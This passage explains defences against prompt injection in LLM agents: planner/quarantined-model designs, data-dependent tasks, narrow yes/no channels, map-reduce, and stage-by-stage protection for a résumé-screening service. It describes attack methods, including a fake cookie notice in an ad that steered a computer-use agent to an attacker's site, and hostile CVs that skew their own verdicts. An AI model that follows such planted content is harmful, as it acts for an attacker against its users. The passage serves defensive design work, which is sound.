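The loss of performance is greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an agent normally decides each click after seeing the result of the last one. Foerster and colleagues instead had the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation that might arise, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design kept at most 57%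 of the performance of the strongest models. Some smaller open models improved by up to 19%, perhaps because a stronger model was now planning for them.

COBRA, a later design of this sort, used about 150,000 planner tokens and cost 59 cents per task on a related benchmark, according to *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026). That is affordable for a task that would take an employee several minutes, but expensive for a service that sorts thousands of short messages.

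### When untrusted text has to change the plan

People often want an assistant to act on what it reads. A user may ask it to do the tasks on a to-do list or pay a bill according to the instructions in a file. The assistant can't do these jobs unless untrusted text can influence its plan, but that influence also gives an attacker a way in. This conflict is the most serious objection to designs such as CaMeL and FIDES.

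Costa and colleagues give a test for which tasks the objection covers. Let $A(d)$ be the set of action sequences that would complete a task when the data are $d$. The task is data independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data:

$$\bigcap_d A(d) \neq \varnothing.$$

Sending a colleague a summary of three emails is data independent, because the assistant always reads, summarises and sends. Creating a calendar event only if an email contains a meeting request is data dependent. The researchers classed 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks as data dependent, compared with 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required the agent to follow instructions in a file, so the policy blocked them as intended.

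They respond by letting untrusted text influence the plan only through a very narrow channel. For the calendar task, the quarantined model answers only yes or no when asked whether there is a meeting request. The planner then decides whether to create an event, and a second quarantined call fills in the date and names. An attacker can cause a false yes, but can't express "send my files to this address" in one bit. If there are several possible actions, the model can choose from a list the developer has approved.

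This works well when someone can list the acceptable actions in advance. The attacker can still choose among them, so every action on the list has to be tolerable even when it is the wrong choice. Each additional question the planner asks also gives the attacker more influence, since ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 cases.

Foerster and colleagues showed that an attacker can influence which approved branch of a plan an agent follows. Their planner had prepared a branch for closing cookie notices. When the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. The plan was unchanged, but it relied on false information from the quarantined model. Comparing the screen with the page's code, or asking a second model, can catch some of these attacks but may miss others.

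The reply fails for a request such as "do whatever this email asks", because nobody can list the acceptable actions beforehand. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) accept this in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current models, and recommend building agents for narrower jobs. An assistant that needs open-ended freedom can ask the user to approve each important action, though they warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe ones.

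### Which strategy protects each stage of the hiring service

The hiring service has a narrow job, so it is easier to restrict than a general assistant. For a résumé-screening assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest either a planner with a quarantined model or a pattern they call map-reduce. In map-reduce, a separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and another component combines the answers. If that component is ordinary code, a hostile CV can affect only its own assessment. This would also protect the internal assistant that compares 50 applicants, because no model would read all 50 records together.

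| Stage | Screening | Training | Limits on effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the CV's text | Can find hidden text | No help | Label the text as the applicant's |
| Retrieve policy passages | Can flag suspicious edits to the store | Helps with planted commands, but may weaken genuine rules | Restrict who can edit, and label each passage |
| Assemble the prompt | Can check the final text | Helps if the CV has its own field | Escaping and special-token encoding stop forged boundaries |
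| Accept the recruiter's changes | Little help against a plausible edit | Little help if the edit has the developer's authority | Keep the template on the server; an ordinary chat can use signed history |
| Query the model | Too late to screen the input | Makes obedience to the CV less likely | Give the model no tools |
| Send the email and update the record | Can inspect the output | No help once the answer is wrong | Checks at each sink block forbidden actions |

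Limits on what the service can do can guarantee that a CV never causes it to email a stranger or change another applicant's record, but they can't guarantee a fair verdict, because the verdict has to depend on the CV. Screening and training can only make a successful attack on the verdict less likely, so the service still needs the licence check and a recruiter's final decision.
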